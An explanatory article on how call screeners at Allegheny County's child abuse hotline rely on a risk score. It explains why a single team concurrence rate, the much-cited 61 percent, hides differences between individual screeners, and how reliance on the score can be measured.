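# How individual screeners differ in their reliance on a risk score, and what team averages hide

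## What does a call screener do with a risk score, and what does a concurrence rate count?

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely some later event is, which a statistical model computes from records about a person or family. Judges in many American courts see such scores when they decide on bail. Since August 2016, the child abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. Hotline staff consider the score alongside whatever else they know about the family and make the decision themselves. The score can therefore affect families only through the staff who read it, and they may not all use it the same way.

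Agencies that want to know how staff use a risk score often report the percentage of decisions that match it. For Allegheny, the best-known figure is 61 percent. Following a single call helps show what that figure measures.

### One call through the hotline

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about a seven-year-old who keeps arriving at school hungry and unwashed. The call screener first sorts the report, or referral, into one of two classes under Pennsylvania law, which are described in the *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). Allegations of physical or sexual abuse are "child protective service" referrals, which the county must investigate. Neglect, truancy, a parent's drug use and other risks of harm are "general protective service" referrals, and the county may choose whether to investigate them. The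 score matters only for this second class, which includes the teacher's call. In 2017 the hotline received 15,768 referrals, 11,751 of them general protective ones, according to the Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

The screener then asks the teacher what happened and who lives in the home. She looks the family up in the county's child welfare system and in court, public assistance and criminal justice records, and may speak to the school or a doctor. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes. Once she has entered the details, she clicks to generate a score from 1 to 20. The model scores every child on the referral, but the screen shows only the highest score, so if one child scores 12 and a sibling 16, she sees 16. County rules require the screener and her supervisor to generate the score before they finalize a decision.

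Next, the screener recommends whether to screen the referral in, which sends it for a formal investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. The supervisor makes the decision, and can also order a field screen, a home visit that leads to one of those two outcomes. Before 2016, screeners mostly gathered information for supervisors to act on. The county gave them the job of making recommendations at the same time as it gave them the score. Because two people contribute to each final decision, it is harder to infer one screener's habits from the record.

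The county attaches a rule only to scores at the top of the scale. A referral with a high enough score is flagged, which means that screening it in is the default and screening it out needs a supervisor's approval. A decision that goes against the score's recommendation is an override. Supervisors may override at their discretion, but they have to document it, and the county reviews what they write. The score plays no part after screening, and the investigator who visits the family never sees it.

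Screeners have not always followed this order. In late 2017, with staff on leave and calls rising, they began sorting referrals by apparent seriousness before anyone had run the score. A week or two later, some referrals they had judged not serious turned out to have high scores. The department later began monitoring the delay. But for part of the period that the 61 percent covers, some staff had formed a view of a case before they saw its score.

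In a survey that the evaluation firm Hornby Zeller Associates ran for the county, more than 60 percent of screeners said they "rarely" or "never" made an additional search of the records when the score was high. Most had already searched, or reasoned that the score came from the same records.

### What the score predicts and what it leaves out

The first version of the tool contained two models. One estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years if the county screened the referral in. The other estimated the chance of a new referral within two years if the county screened it out. The screen showed the higher score without saying which model it came from. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the methodology report on the second version, gives the example of an older child who scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral,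 and a younger child who scores 7 and 11. The screener sees 15, the highest of the four scores. A high number could therefore mean that a child was likely to be removed from home, or only that another referral was likely.

That second meaning caused problems because a custody dispute can lead to repeated calls about the same issue, and screeners saw no need for an investigator in many of the high-scoring cases. The second version, in use from 29 November 2018, predicts only removal.

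Removal is a stand-in for serious abuse and neglect, which the county cares about but no database records directly. A removal also depends on what caseworkers and a judge do. As a check, Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the scores to hospital data. The odds of a hospital encounter for injury after a high-risk referral were 1.73 times the odds after other referrals. So the score carries information about harm, though the developers didn't train the model to predict harm. The Department of Human Services' current page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* blurs the distinction between removal and harm by describing the score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

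The score is also a rank rather than a probability. A 20 means that the child falls in the top 5 percent of the referrals used to build the model. Given one child whom a court later removed and one whom it did not, the first version of the model scored the removed child higher about 70 percent of the time, and the second version about 76 percent. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

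The model also works from incomplete information. The first version did not use the allegation itself. It would have scored the teacher's call from the family's history with child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health services and public benefits, and the report of a hungry child would not have affected the result. The county added the type of allegation in the second version because screeners asked for it, but a category such as neglect contains far less detail than a teacher can give in twenty minutes. Screeners in the Hornby Zeller survey complained that the score could not account for a family's individual circumstances, such as services that were already improving matters at home. Some families have too little history to be scored at all, as was the case for about 10 percent of incoming referrals in April 2017.

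### Which rules applied when

The rules have changed several times, and most of the data on individual screeners date from the early versions. The table combines the county's descriptions with the chronology in an appendix to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023).

| Period | Target of the model | Default: screen in | Default: screen out |
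|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 (version 1) | Removal or re-referral, whichever scores higher | Removal score at the top of the scale | None |
| From 29 November 2018 (version 2) | Removal | Score of 18 to 20, with a child of about 16 or younger | Score of 1 to 10, all children 12 or older |
| From 26 October 2019 | Removal (model re-estimated in July 2019) | As before | Score of 1 to 12, all children 7 or older |
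| As described in April 2024 | Removal | Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | Score of 1 to 12, all children 7 or older |

The table simplifies the county's documents, which are inconsistent about whether the first version flagged removal scores of 18 and up or only those above 18, and about whether a 16-year-old counts under the later rule. Since version 2, a flagged referral shows "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, so a screener can no longer tell an 18 from a 20.

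On its current page, as of 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the tool is in use to support professional judgment, not replace it, but gives no version number or cut-offs. The department's research summary of April 2024 has the fullest recent account of the protocol, and it is uncertain whether the same thresholds still apply. The figures from 2016 to 2019 can't be taken as a description of the hotline today. Some of the scores shown on screen in those years were also wrong because of a technical fault.

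### What the 61 percent counts

A concurrence rate is the share of decisions, in a stated set of cases, that match what the score recommends. It depends heavily on which cases are in the set. The county's figure is the share of referrals marked by the tool for automatic screen-in between 1 December 2016 and 29 November 2018 that staff did screen in. Staff sent 61 of every 100 such referrals for investigation and closed the other 39.

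The starting date probably reflects a change in which calls the tool could score. Until the end of November 2016, it produced a score only if a child on the call already had a county identification number, so many newborns whose parents had long records received no score. From December, a match for any child or adult was enough.

Most of the hotline's work lies outside this denominator. Abuse allegations are not in it, because the law settles them. Referrals without a score are not in it, and neither is any referral that scored below the flag. The department did publish how often staff screened in those other groups over the same two years:

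| Score shown | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Flagged ("mandatory") | 61% |
| High | 47% |
| Medium | 42% |
| Low | 31% |
| No score | 23% |
| All | 41% |

Staff screened in nearly a third of the families with low scores. Under the first version of the tool, those decisions could not count as departures from the score, because a low score came with no recommendation. The 61 percent figure covers only what staff did when the tool recommended investigation.

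Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that from late October 2019 staff screened in 81.9 percent of high-risk-protocol cases, 20 points above the earlier figure. But they count cases differently. Their unit is a child in an episode, which is a cluster of referrals within 14 days of one another, so a family with three children enters the count three times. An episode counts as screened in if staff screened in any referral in it. The flag also came from a different model by then, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. Concurrence may well have risen, but the size of any increase cannot be determined from these two figures.

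The county did not aim for 100 percent concurrence. It said in 2019 that decisions "are not required to align with the AFST score", and there are good reasons for that position. The model ranks families imperfectly, and on a stand-in for harm. In research on the county's practice before the tool, only about half of the children whom the model would have scored as highest risk entered foster care within two years of being screened in. The screener, meanwhile, has spoken to the teacher and perhaps to the doctor. If the doctor saw the child yesterday and can explain the weight loss, the supervisor has information that no model built on administrative records could supply, and so has grounds to depart from a score of 19. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman 2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found them giving this kind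 of reason. When they differed from the score, they pointed to its weight on history and its lack of context. They also paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded the middling ones.

The county was still not satisfied with 61 percent. In the same 2019 document, the department wrote that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" and that it was considering a stronger approach for the highest and lowest scores. It explained the overrides by noting that many flagged children were older, with allegations that did not feel like abuse or neglect to staff, while the model scored them high because of their long histories. Such overrides reflect a disagreement about whom a child abuse investigation is for, and have little to do with facts the model lacks. The hospital data gave the county some support, since these children did face a higher risk of serious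 injury, including self-inflicted injury.

### Trust and reliance

Matches between decision and score are easy to count, but an agency usually wants to know whether the score influenced the decision and whether it should have. Answering those questions takes four more terms. The examples below are invented.

Trust is a person's belief that the score is a good guide. A screener who tells a colleague that the tool "usually gets it right" is expressing trust, whether or not she follows the score on her next call.

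Reliance is how much the score changes a person's decision from what it would have been without the score. Suppose a screener is about to recommend closing the teacher's report, sees a 17, and recommends an investigation instead. She has relied on the score. If she had already meant to recommend an investigation, she would have agreed with the score without relying on it. Agreement without reliance is fairly common. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince applied the later model to cases from before August 2016, when staff had no score to follow, and found that staff had screened in 50.8 percent of those with high-risk scores.

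Screeners can rely on a score without fully trusting it. In the follow-up survey of February 2017, half of the screeners said they were confident of the tool's ability to assess risk, but 72 percent reported using it at least occasionally, so some evidently used a score they had doubts about. Eleven percent said they always used it. The published percentages all fit a group of 18 people, in which one person's answer would change a percentage by more than five points, and reported use is only a rough guide to reliance as defined here. Some screeners have also spoken of pressure not to override the score, which could lead them to follow it despite their doubts.

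Over-reliance means following the score when the person has other information that should have led them to depart from it. Suppose the first version shows a 17 for a family in a custody fight. The screener has learned from the school and the pediatrician that the children are well and that the same relative has made the same complaint four times. She still recommends an investigation because 17 is a high score.

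Under-reliance is the reverse error, in which someone departs from the score when following it would have led to a better decision. For example, a truancy report about a 15-year-old boy arrives with a flag, and the supervisor screens it out as a school matter without looking at the history behind the score. That history includes two earlier stays in care and a recent self-inflicted injury, and an investigator would have found that the boy was in danger.

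Psychologists have named two tendencies that can lead to such errors. Automation bias is a tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and give too little weight to evidence against them. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to discount an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicts better than the person does. Both terms describe a person's disposition, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happened in a particular case. A tired screener with neither disposition can still make either error.

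## What can one concurrence rate for a whole team hide?

A hotline can report the same concurrence rate whether all its screeners use the score well or some rely on it too much and others too little. An invented example with round numbers shows how.

### Two teams at 61 percent

In a simplified example, two hotlines each employ ten screeners, and each screener decides alone on 100 flagged referrals over a year. In Team A, everyone screens in 61 referrals. In Team B, six people screen in 95 each and the other four screen in 10 each. Both teams screen in 610 of their 1,000 referrals (10 × 61 for Team A and 6 × 95 + 4 × 10 for Team B), so both hotlines report a concurrence rate of 61 percent.

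Now suppose that 61 of each screener's 100 referrals warrant an investigation. No agency knows which ones do, but imagining that we know lets us count mistakes. A perfect team would screen in 61 percent, so both teams' rates appear ideal.

Team B has made at least 408 mistakes. A screener who sends out 95 investigators when only 61 families need one orders at least 34 needless investigations, so six such screeners order at least 204. A screener who sends out only 10 wrongly closes at least 51 reports, so four such screeners wrongly close at least 204. The totals are higher if the screeners also choose their cases badly.

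| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged referrals screened in | 610 of 1,000 | 610 of 1,000 |
| Concurrence rate | 61% | 61% |
| Needless investigations | 0 to 390 | 204 to 274 |
| Wrongful closures | 0 to 390 | 204 to 274 |
| All errors | 0 to 780 | 408 to 548 |

The two kinds of error cancel in the team rate. Each needless investigation adds one to the number screened in, and each wrongful closure subtracts one, so the gap between the team rate and the ideal rate depends only on the difference between the two counts. For Team B that difference is zero, because it made 204 errors of each kind. But a needless investigation of one family does not protect a child in another whose report the hotline wrongly closed.

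Team A's range is wider than Team B's. Its screeners could each have screened in the right 61 referrals and made no errors. They could also each have screened in all 39 referrals that didn't warrant it, plus 22 that did, and closed the other 39 that did warrant it, making 78 errors each, or 780 for the team. Two screeners in Team A could therefore have identical personal rates even if one made no errors and the other made 78.

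So the spread in screeners' rates is a separate problem from their choice of cases. Suppose everyone in both teams kept to their own rate but chose referrals at random. Each team would then make about 476 errors on average. The chance of an error on a referral screened in at rate p is 0.39p + 0.61(1 − p), which is linear in p, so the expected number of errors depends only on the team's average rate. If Team A chose at random and Team B chose as well as its rates permit, Team A would make more errors. We could detect Team B's problem from individual screeners' rates, but we couldn't use those rates to rule out a problem in Team A.

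These errors also don't measure reliance directly. Each wrongful closure is under-reliance, but a needless investigation is over-reliance only if the screener had good reason to override the score. Some of the 610 matches would have happened even if the screeners hadn't seen a score.

### How much spread one rate allows

A short formula gives the limits. Let p be one screener's concurrence rate over the long run, and let c be the team rate. If everyone has the same caseload, c is the plain average of the p values, and

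c(1 − c) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

where E means the average over screeners and Var(p) is the variance of their rates, meaning the average squared distance from c. The left side is the total variation in the team's decisions, with 1 for a flagged referral screened in and 0 for one closed. The first term on the right is the variation within each person's own caseload, averaged over the team. The second is the variation between people.

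The average of p is c, and by the definition of variance the average of p² is c² + Var(p). The average of p(1 − p) is therefore c − c² − Var(p), and adding Var(p) to both sides gives the identity.

A published team rate fixes the left side and leaves the split on the right open. At c = 0.61 the left side is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.2379, and very different workforces fit it:

| How the staff divide | Average of p(1 − p) | Var(p) | Standard deviation |
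|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 61% | 0.2379 | 0 | 0 |
| Half at 71%, half at 51% | 0.2279 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| Six at 95%, four at 10% (Team B) | 0.0645 | 0.1734 | 0.42 |
| 61% of staff always concur, 39% never do | 0 | 0.2379 | 0.49 |

At a team rate of 61 percent, the standard deviation of the screeners' individual rates (the square root of the variance) can be anything from zero to 0.49. For a team of exactly ten, the maximum is 0.48, because 61 percent of ten people is not a whole number. The standard deviation can't exceed 0.50 at any team rate, so a rate of 61 percent rules out almost nothing. Higher rates narrow the range slowly. At 82 percent the maximum is still 0.38, which a hotline would reach if about four-fifths of its staff always followed the flag and the rest never did. At 98 percent it falls to 0.14. The formula applies to long-run rates, and observed rates will also differ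 somewhat by chance.

Allegheny County has not published its 61 percent figure by screener, so where it falls in this range is unknown. The nearest published figures come from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), which predates their 2023 evaluation. For each of 11 regular screeners, they estimated the share of children she would have screened in if all 11 had faced the same mix of cases. The standard deviation of those shares was 4.0 percentage points before the tool and 3.5 after, a change that chance could easily have produced. These screeners differed far less than those on Team B. But the shares cover all the referrals on which the county had a choice, whatever their score, so a screener who followed the flags closely and one who ignored them could both have screened in half their referrals over the year.

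There is some reason to expect screeners to differ in their reliance on the tool, because only half of those surveyed expressed confidence in it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) adds that full-time screeners were slightly less confident than part-time ones. But confidence in the tool doesn't show how much screeners rely on it. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) reports that supervisors override the default decisions "regularly", which could mean that every supervisor overrode one flag in ten or that two supervisors overrode most of theirs.

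Allegheny County once used the team rate to help explain a result about differences between screeners. It had hoped the tool would make screeners more consistent with one another, but the evaluation detected no improvement. In its 2019 summary, the county's Department of Human Services explained that the evaluation could have detected only a large improvement, and that screeners had gained more say in decisions at the same time, which allowed their differences to have more effect. It also pointed to "considerable lack of concurrence" by call screeners, citing the team rate of 61 percent.

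The reasoning behind the last explanation is sensible, since a score that staff ignore can't bring their decisions closer together. But the 61 percent is weak support for it. That rate would fit equally well if the score had made ten screeners more alike or if it had made them less alike, with six accepting it and four rejecting it. The rate also counts final decisions, which supervisors make, so it doesn't measure call screeners alone.

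### When staffing moves the rate

In practice, some screeners handle more flagged referrals than others, so the team rate is an average weighted by how many each person handles. It can change because screeners start agreeing with the score more or less often, or because referrals shift from one screener to another.

Suppose the four Team B screeners who rarely concur cut their hours, so that they handle 40 flagged referrals each and the other six handle 140 each. Nobody changes how they decide. The six screen in 133 each and the four screen in 4 each, for a total of 814 out of 1,000, and the team rate rises from 61 to 81 percent. If every screener's own rate had also fallen by five points, the team rate would still have risen, to 76 percent. A manager who saw only the team figure would conclude that screeners were agreeing with the score more often, even though every one of them was agreeing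 with it less.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, counted 76 people who screened calls at the Allegheny hotline between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven senior screeners, who had also done the job before the risk-score tool was introduced, handled 40.7 percent of the referrals. Sixteen junior screeners, who started after the tool was introduced, handled 34.1 percent, and 49 people classed as temporary handled 25.2 percent. At every score shown, the seniors screened in a larger share of referrals than the other two groups. If more of the calls had gone to seniors, the hotline's overall screen-in rate would probably have risen even if no screener had changed their habits.

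The 2019 evaluation contains a real example of both cancelling and weighting. Its figures are the percentages of children in all general protective referrals whom staff screened in. These are not concurrence rates, but the arithmetic is the same.

| | January 2015 to July 2016 | December 2016 to May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 regular screeners | 48.2% of 20,848 | 52.7% of 20,407 |
| All other screeners | 48.3% of 10,328 | 36.1% of 13,117 |
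| Everyone | 48.2% of 31,176 | 46.2% of 33,524 |

The two-point drop in the bottom row combines a rise of more than four points in the regulars' rate with a fall of twelve points in everyone else's. Someone who read only that row might infer that staff in general had become slightly more reluctant to investigate. The regulars also handled a smaller share of the children, 61 percent instead of 67. Had their share stayed at 67 percent, with the later rates unchanged, the overall rate would have been 47.2 percent, so by this calculation the shift in work caused about half of the drop. It had this effect only because the two groups' rates had diverged; at the earlier rates, which were almost identical, the shift would have had almost no effect.

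The twelve-point fall among the other screeners does not show that individuals changed how they screened, because the group's members were not the same in both periods. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince put anyone with fewer than 350 referrals in either period in that group, so it included staff who left before the tool arrived and staff who joined afterwards. The newcomers may have screened in fewer families from their first day. The percentages are also unadjusted for differences in the referrals each group received.

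### Why smaller groups help only in part

An agency can improve on a single concurrence rate by publishing separate rates by month, office or job grade, but each of these is still an average over several people.

Suppose Team B has five senior and five junior screeners, and each grade has three people with concurrence rates of 95 percent and two with rates of 10 percent. Each grade then has a rate of 61 percent, so a breakdown by grade shows no difference. Two offices split the same way would also match, and so would every month of the year if the same people kept the same shares of the work. If all four low-rate screeners are senior instead, the junior rate is 95 percent and the senior rate is 27 percent. The breakdown now shows a large gap, but no senior screener has a rate close to 27 percent, since four are at 10 percent and one is at 95.

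Var(p) for the whole team is again the sum of two parts, the variance between the group averages and the average variance within the groups, with each group weighted by its size. A published breakdown gives only the first part. A gap between grades therefore proves that people differ by at least that much, but people within each grade may still differ when there is no gap.

The average change among the 11 regular screeners is a poor guide to what any one of them did. After adjustment for case mix, their average screen-in rate rose by 1.8 points when the tool arrived, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 7.5. Seven screeners' rates rose and four fell. Some of that range is surely noise. The estimate for the screener with the largest fall is consistent with anything from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 3, and none of the four falls was statistically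 significant.

A breakdown works best when it separates groups in which decisions differ. In their 2023 evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the chance of a child being screened in had risen by about two percentage points compared with the period before any tool. When they divided the children by risk category, nearly all of the increase came from those the later model placed under the high-risk protocol. The default applied to that category, so it was the natural place to look. But nobody knows in advance whether a screener's reliance on the score varies with her grade, her office, her supervisor or none of them.

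Dividing the rate by month can show whether it moved at the same time as a new rule or a wave of hiring, but it can't separate the two if both happened in the same month. Cheng and Chouldechova had 1,494 flagged referrals for the twenty months to July 2018, and staff screened in 63 percent of them. This figure differs slightly from the county's, perhaps because they left out referrals on which staff had no choice. The total is only about 75 referrals a month for the whole hotline, so dividing each month's referrals by grade and office as well leaves very few in each cell.

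### Is the average enough to judge a program?

A county can make a reasonable case for publishing only the team average. Residents want to know what the county's hotline does as a whole. A rate based on a thousand referrals is also steadier than ten rates based on a hundred each, and publishing it doesn't expose individual screeners to blame for what may be bad luck.

That defense is right for some questions, most clearly for total workload. Team A and Team B each send 610 families for investigation, and if an investigation takes the same time whoever ordered it, the teams need the same number of investigators. The 2019 evaluation estimated that the hotline screened in about 53 fewer children each month than before the tool, with a margin of error from 113 fewer to 6 more. The county could plan its staffing from that figure without knowing who had taken which call.

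An average can also help an agency judge whether its hotline's decisions have improved, if it averages results rather than agreement with the score, but opposite changes among screeners can still cancel out. The evaluation measured accuracy partly by the share of screened-out children who were not referred again within 60 days. For the whole staff, that share went from 85.0 to 84.3 percent, a change small enough to be chance. It fell from 85.2 to 82.5 percent for the 11 regulars and rose from 84.4 to 86.4 percent for the other screeners, and both changes were too large to attribute to chance. The caveats about changing staff and unadjusted cases also apply here.

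The defense fails when the question is whether similar families get similar treatment. In Team B, a family's chance of an investigation is 95 percent if one of the six takes the call and 10 percent if one of the four does. There are 45 ways to pick two screeners from ten, and in 24 of them, one comes from each group. So if two families with equally worrying reports reach different screeners, their chances of an investigation will more likely than not differ by 85 percentage points. Equal rates would remove that gap but wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. If two Team A screeners reviewed the same 100 referrals, they could agree on every one or disagree on as many as 78.

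This matters for Allegheny because consistency was one of the two goals the county named for the tool in 2016, along with accuracy. The 2019 evaluation tested both, though it had only 11 people to study. The 2023 evaluation lists better short- and longer-term outcomes and smaller racial disparities as goals, but not consistency between screeners.

An average is also a bad basis for choosing training. Suppose the managers of both teams decide that 61 percent is too low and run a course to urge everyone to trust the flag, and each screener's rate rises by ten points, up to a maximum of 100 percent. In Team A, where there may have been no mistakes before, each screener now opens at least 10 needless investigations. In Team B, the six who already followed nearly every flag now follow all of them, and the other four reach 20 percent. The minimum number of families investigated needlessly in Team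 B rises from 204 to 234, and the minimum number of wrongful closures falls from 204 to 164. The minimum total of errors therefore falls by only 10, from 408 to 398.

Team B needs two different courses. The six should practice spotting cases where what they know about the family outweighs the score, and the four should learn what the score captures that they tend to miss. If both courses worked perfectly and all ten screeners sent exactly the right 61 referrals for investigation, Team B would go from at least 408 errors to none, but its concurrence rate would still be 61 percent.

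## How can following the score be told apart from merely agreeing with it?

A screener who sends 95 of her 100 flagged referrals for investigation may be relying on the flag, or she may be cautious and would have sent the same 95 without it. To find out which, an agency would have to know what she would have decided about the same referrals if she hadn't seen the score.

An ordinary case record doesn't show what a screener would have decided without the score. It holds one decision per referral, and the screener had usually seen the score before making it. Experimenters can get closer by asking people to decide twice, before and after seeing the score, or by hiding the score at random.

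### The arithmetic of agreement

Take one screener's flagged referrals. Let q be the share she would have screened in without a score, and let r be the chance that she switches to screening in when she would otherwise have closed the referral. Assume for now that people only ever switch toward the score, so that a flag never leads anyone to close a referral she would have screened in. Her concurrence rate c is then the share q that she would have screened in anyway, plus a fraction r of the remaining 1 − q:

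c = q + (1 − q)r

Solving for r gives r = (c − q)/(1 − q). The table applies this to a screener with 100 flagged referrals and a concurrence rate of 61 percent.

| Would have screened in without the score | Decisions the flag changed | Chance of switching (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 of the other 100 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 41 of the other 80 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 11 of the other 50 | 0.22 |
| 55 | 6 of the other 45 | 0.13 |
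| 61 | 0 of the other 39 | 0 |

When she is inclined to close a referral, the flag changes her mind about one time in eight if q is 0.55, and about half the time if q is 0.20. The estimate of r is also sensitive to small errors in q. If an agency knows only that q is between 0.50 and 0.60, r could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.22.

Under the same assumption, r cannot exceed c, so low concurrence rates are more informative than high ones. Someone who screens in 10 percent of flagged referrals switches toward the flag at most one time in ten, whatever she would have done without it. For someone who screens in 95 percent, r could be anything from zero to 0.95.

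Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2023 figures for Allegheny give a rough estimate of r. If q is the 50.8 percent from before the tool and c is the 81.9 percent from late 2019 onward, r is about 0.63. But this q comes from decisions made more than three years earlier, partly by other people and about other families. If staff had become more cautious for some unrelated reason, r would wrongly include that change as an effect of the score.

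The assumption about switching may be wrong too. Let a be the chance that a screener who would have screened in a flagged referral closes it after seeing the score. The formula becomes

c = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)r

With q at 0.55, a concurrence rate of 61 percent fits an r of 0.13 and an a of zero. It also fits an r of 0.40 and an a of about 0.22, in which case the score has changed 30 decisions in 100 instead of 6. A screener could have a sensible reason to switch away from a flag. Suppose she is leaning toward an investigation because of a family's long history. She sees a 19, remembers that the score is based largely on history, looks again at the new allegation, and finds it thin.

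### Judging twice

The most direct way to learn q is to ask for it in a two-step experiment, in which a participant judges a case unaided, sees the advice, and then judges the case again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 20 used a step-by-step procedure of this kind. Four showed the advice alongside the case, so at least two experiments used both procedures. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats the person's own prior prediction as almost essential to a study of reliance.

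For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the switch fraction, which is a direct measurement of r. It is the share of cases in which a person switched to the advice, counting only cases where their first answer differed from it. If a screener first closes 45 of 100 flagged referrals and changes her mind on 6 of those 45 after seeing the flag, her switch fraction is 6/45, or 0.13.

Some researchers use "reliance" to mean agreement. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, an experiment with ChatGPT, defines each student's "behavioral reliance" as the share of final answers that match the chatbot's recommendation. It codes revisions toward the advice separately. If a student would have given the chatbot's answer without seeing it, the match counts toward behavioral reliance but not as a revision.

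For numerical judgments, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a screener first rates a family's risk at 40 out of 100, then sees the model's estimate of 80 and changes her rating to 50. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first rating and the model's estimate, so her weight of advice is 10/40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

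Neither measure works when the screener's first answer matches the advice, because there is no switch to count and the formula for weight of advice divides by zero. The score may still have affected the screener, for instance by making her more confident in a decision she might otherwise have dropped when her supervisor objected. Some experimenters therefore also ask people how confident they are before and after the advice.

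Initial agreement can also distort comparisons between people. A cautious screener disagrees with the flag only on the few referrals that look harmless even to her. A reluctant screener disagrees far more often, including on close calls. The cautious screener could have the lower switch fraction simply because the cases she disagrees on are harder to change anyone's mind about. A fair comparison requires both people to judge the same cases, and even then they will disagree with the advice on different subsets.

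The weight of advice also means little when the advice is close to the first answer. If the screener's first answer is 40, the model's is 42, and she rounds her final answer to 45, her weight is 2.5. If she drops to 39, it is −0.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, therefore excluded rounds in which the advice and first forecast were less than five units apart and limited the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. The resulting average weights were 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

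Cutting off the ratios removes the people who moved away from the advice or overshot it. The method of averaging also affects the result. When the same study fitted one common weight to the pooled rounds, the weight was 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the personal one, so both figures rose and their order reversed. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and the order may mean nothing. The rise could come from how the pooled method treats large gaps. If someone ignores advice that is 10 points away and moves 30 points toward advice that is 40 points away, the plain average of her weights is 0.375. A least-squares fit gives the larger gap sixteen times the influence and returns 0.71. Each participant saw only two rounds per source, which is too few to say much about any one person by either method.

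A hotline would have trouble using the weight of advice. The formula requires the person's judgment and the advice to be on the same scale, but the Allegheny score runs from 1 to 20 and the screener decides whether to send an investigator. She could accept that a family scores 17 out of 20 for the risk of removal and still see no reason to investigate this call. The switch fraction fits the decision better, but only where the score comes with a recommendation.

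Asking for a first answer can also change the behavior the experiment is meant to measure. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes that making people deliberate before they see the advice may reduce over-reliance and possibly increase under-reliance. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after spending time and effort deciding alone. A two-step experiment could therefore understate how much people rely on a score they see from the start. Allegheny's procedure falls between these two designs, because the screener usually knows the case before she generates the score but hasn't had to write down a recommendation.

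### How much participants differ

Two experiments published in 2026 report enough detail to show how individuals varied around the average. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, offering a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, aggressive or conservative, assigned at random, and could revise their first choice.

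This design can measure the average influence of advice without using people's first answers. Choi and colleagues placed every final portfolio on a scale from the conservative recommendation, at 0, to the aggressive one, at 1. If everyone had adopted the advice, the two groups' averages would have been 1 apart, and if everyone had ignored it, they would have been about equal. The gap was about 0.37, so the groups' final portfolios differed, on average, by about 37 percent as much as the recommendations did.

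That average may describe few of the participants. Nineteen percent did not revise at all. Those who did revise made about half of the suggested change, with a mean weight of 0.51, which brings the mean for everyone to about 0.41. The difference between these two groups alone gives the individual weights a standard deviation of at least 0.20. Some participants also made changes that the AI hadn't suggested, which a single weight can't capture. But each person had only one chance to revise, so it's unclear whether those who left their portfolio alone would do so every time.

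In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one or more AI models with an explanation, and then answered again. Each model was right on 70 percent of the test cases.

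In two of Tsuchiya and Baba's comparisons, the average switch fractions were 0.84 and 0.44, with standard deviations across participants of 0.27 and 0.28. These spreads are wide, since the standard deviation of such fractions can't exceed 0.50.

Part of any such spread is luck. If all participants had the same 0.44 chance of switching and each disagreed with the advice five times, their observed switch fractions would still have a standard deviation of 0.22, or 0.16 with ten disagreements each. A spread of 0.28 is larger than either, which suggests real differences between people. But it overstates the size of those differences because it also includes luck. An agency that ranked its staff by raw switch fractions would therefore rank them partly by luck.

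*Mix and Match* argues more broadly that researchers too often model one average decision-maker, and proposes treating study participants as a mixture of distinct types. It is unclear whether professionals divide into the same types, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. A crowdworker guessing a stranger's income lacks the kind of information a screener can weigh against the model, such as a phone call with a teacher.

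### Hiding the score at random

A busy hotline can't easily collect two answers on every call, one before the screener sees the score and one after. Instead, the software can compute a score for every referral, show it for a random half and hide it for the rest, so that the two halves are alike on average. Among referrals that qualify for a flag, the screen-in rate in the hidden half estimates q, the rate in the shown half estimates c, and the formula gives r.

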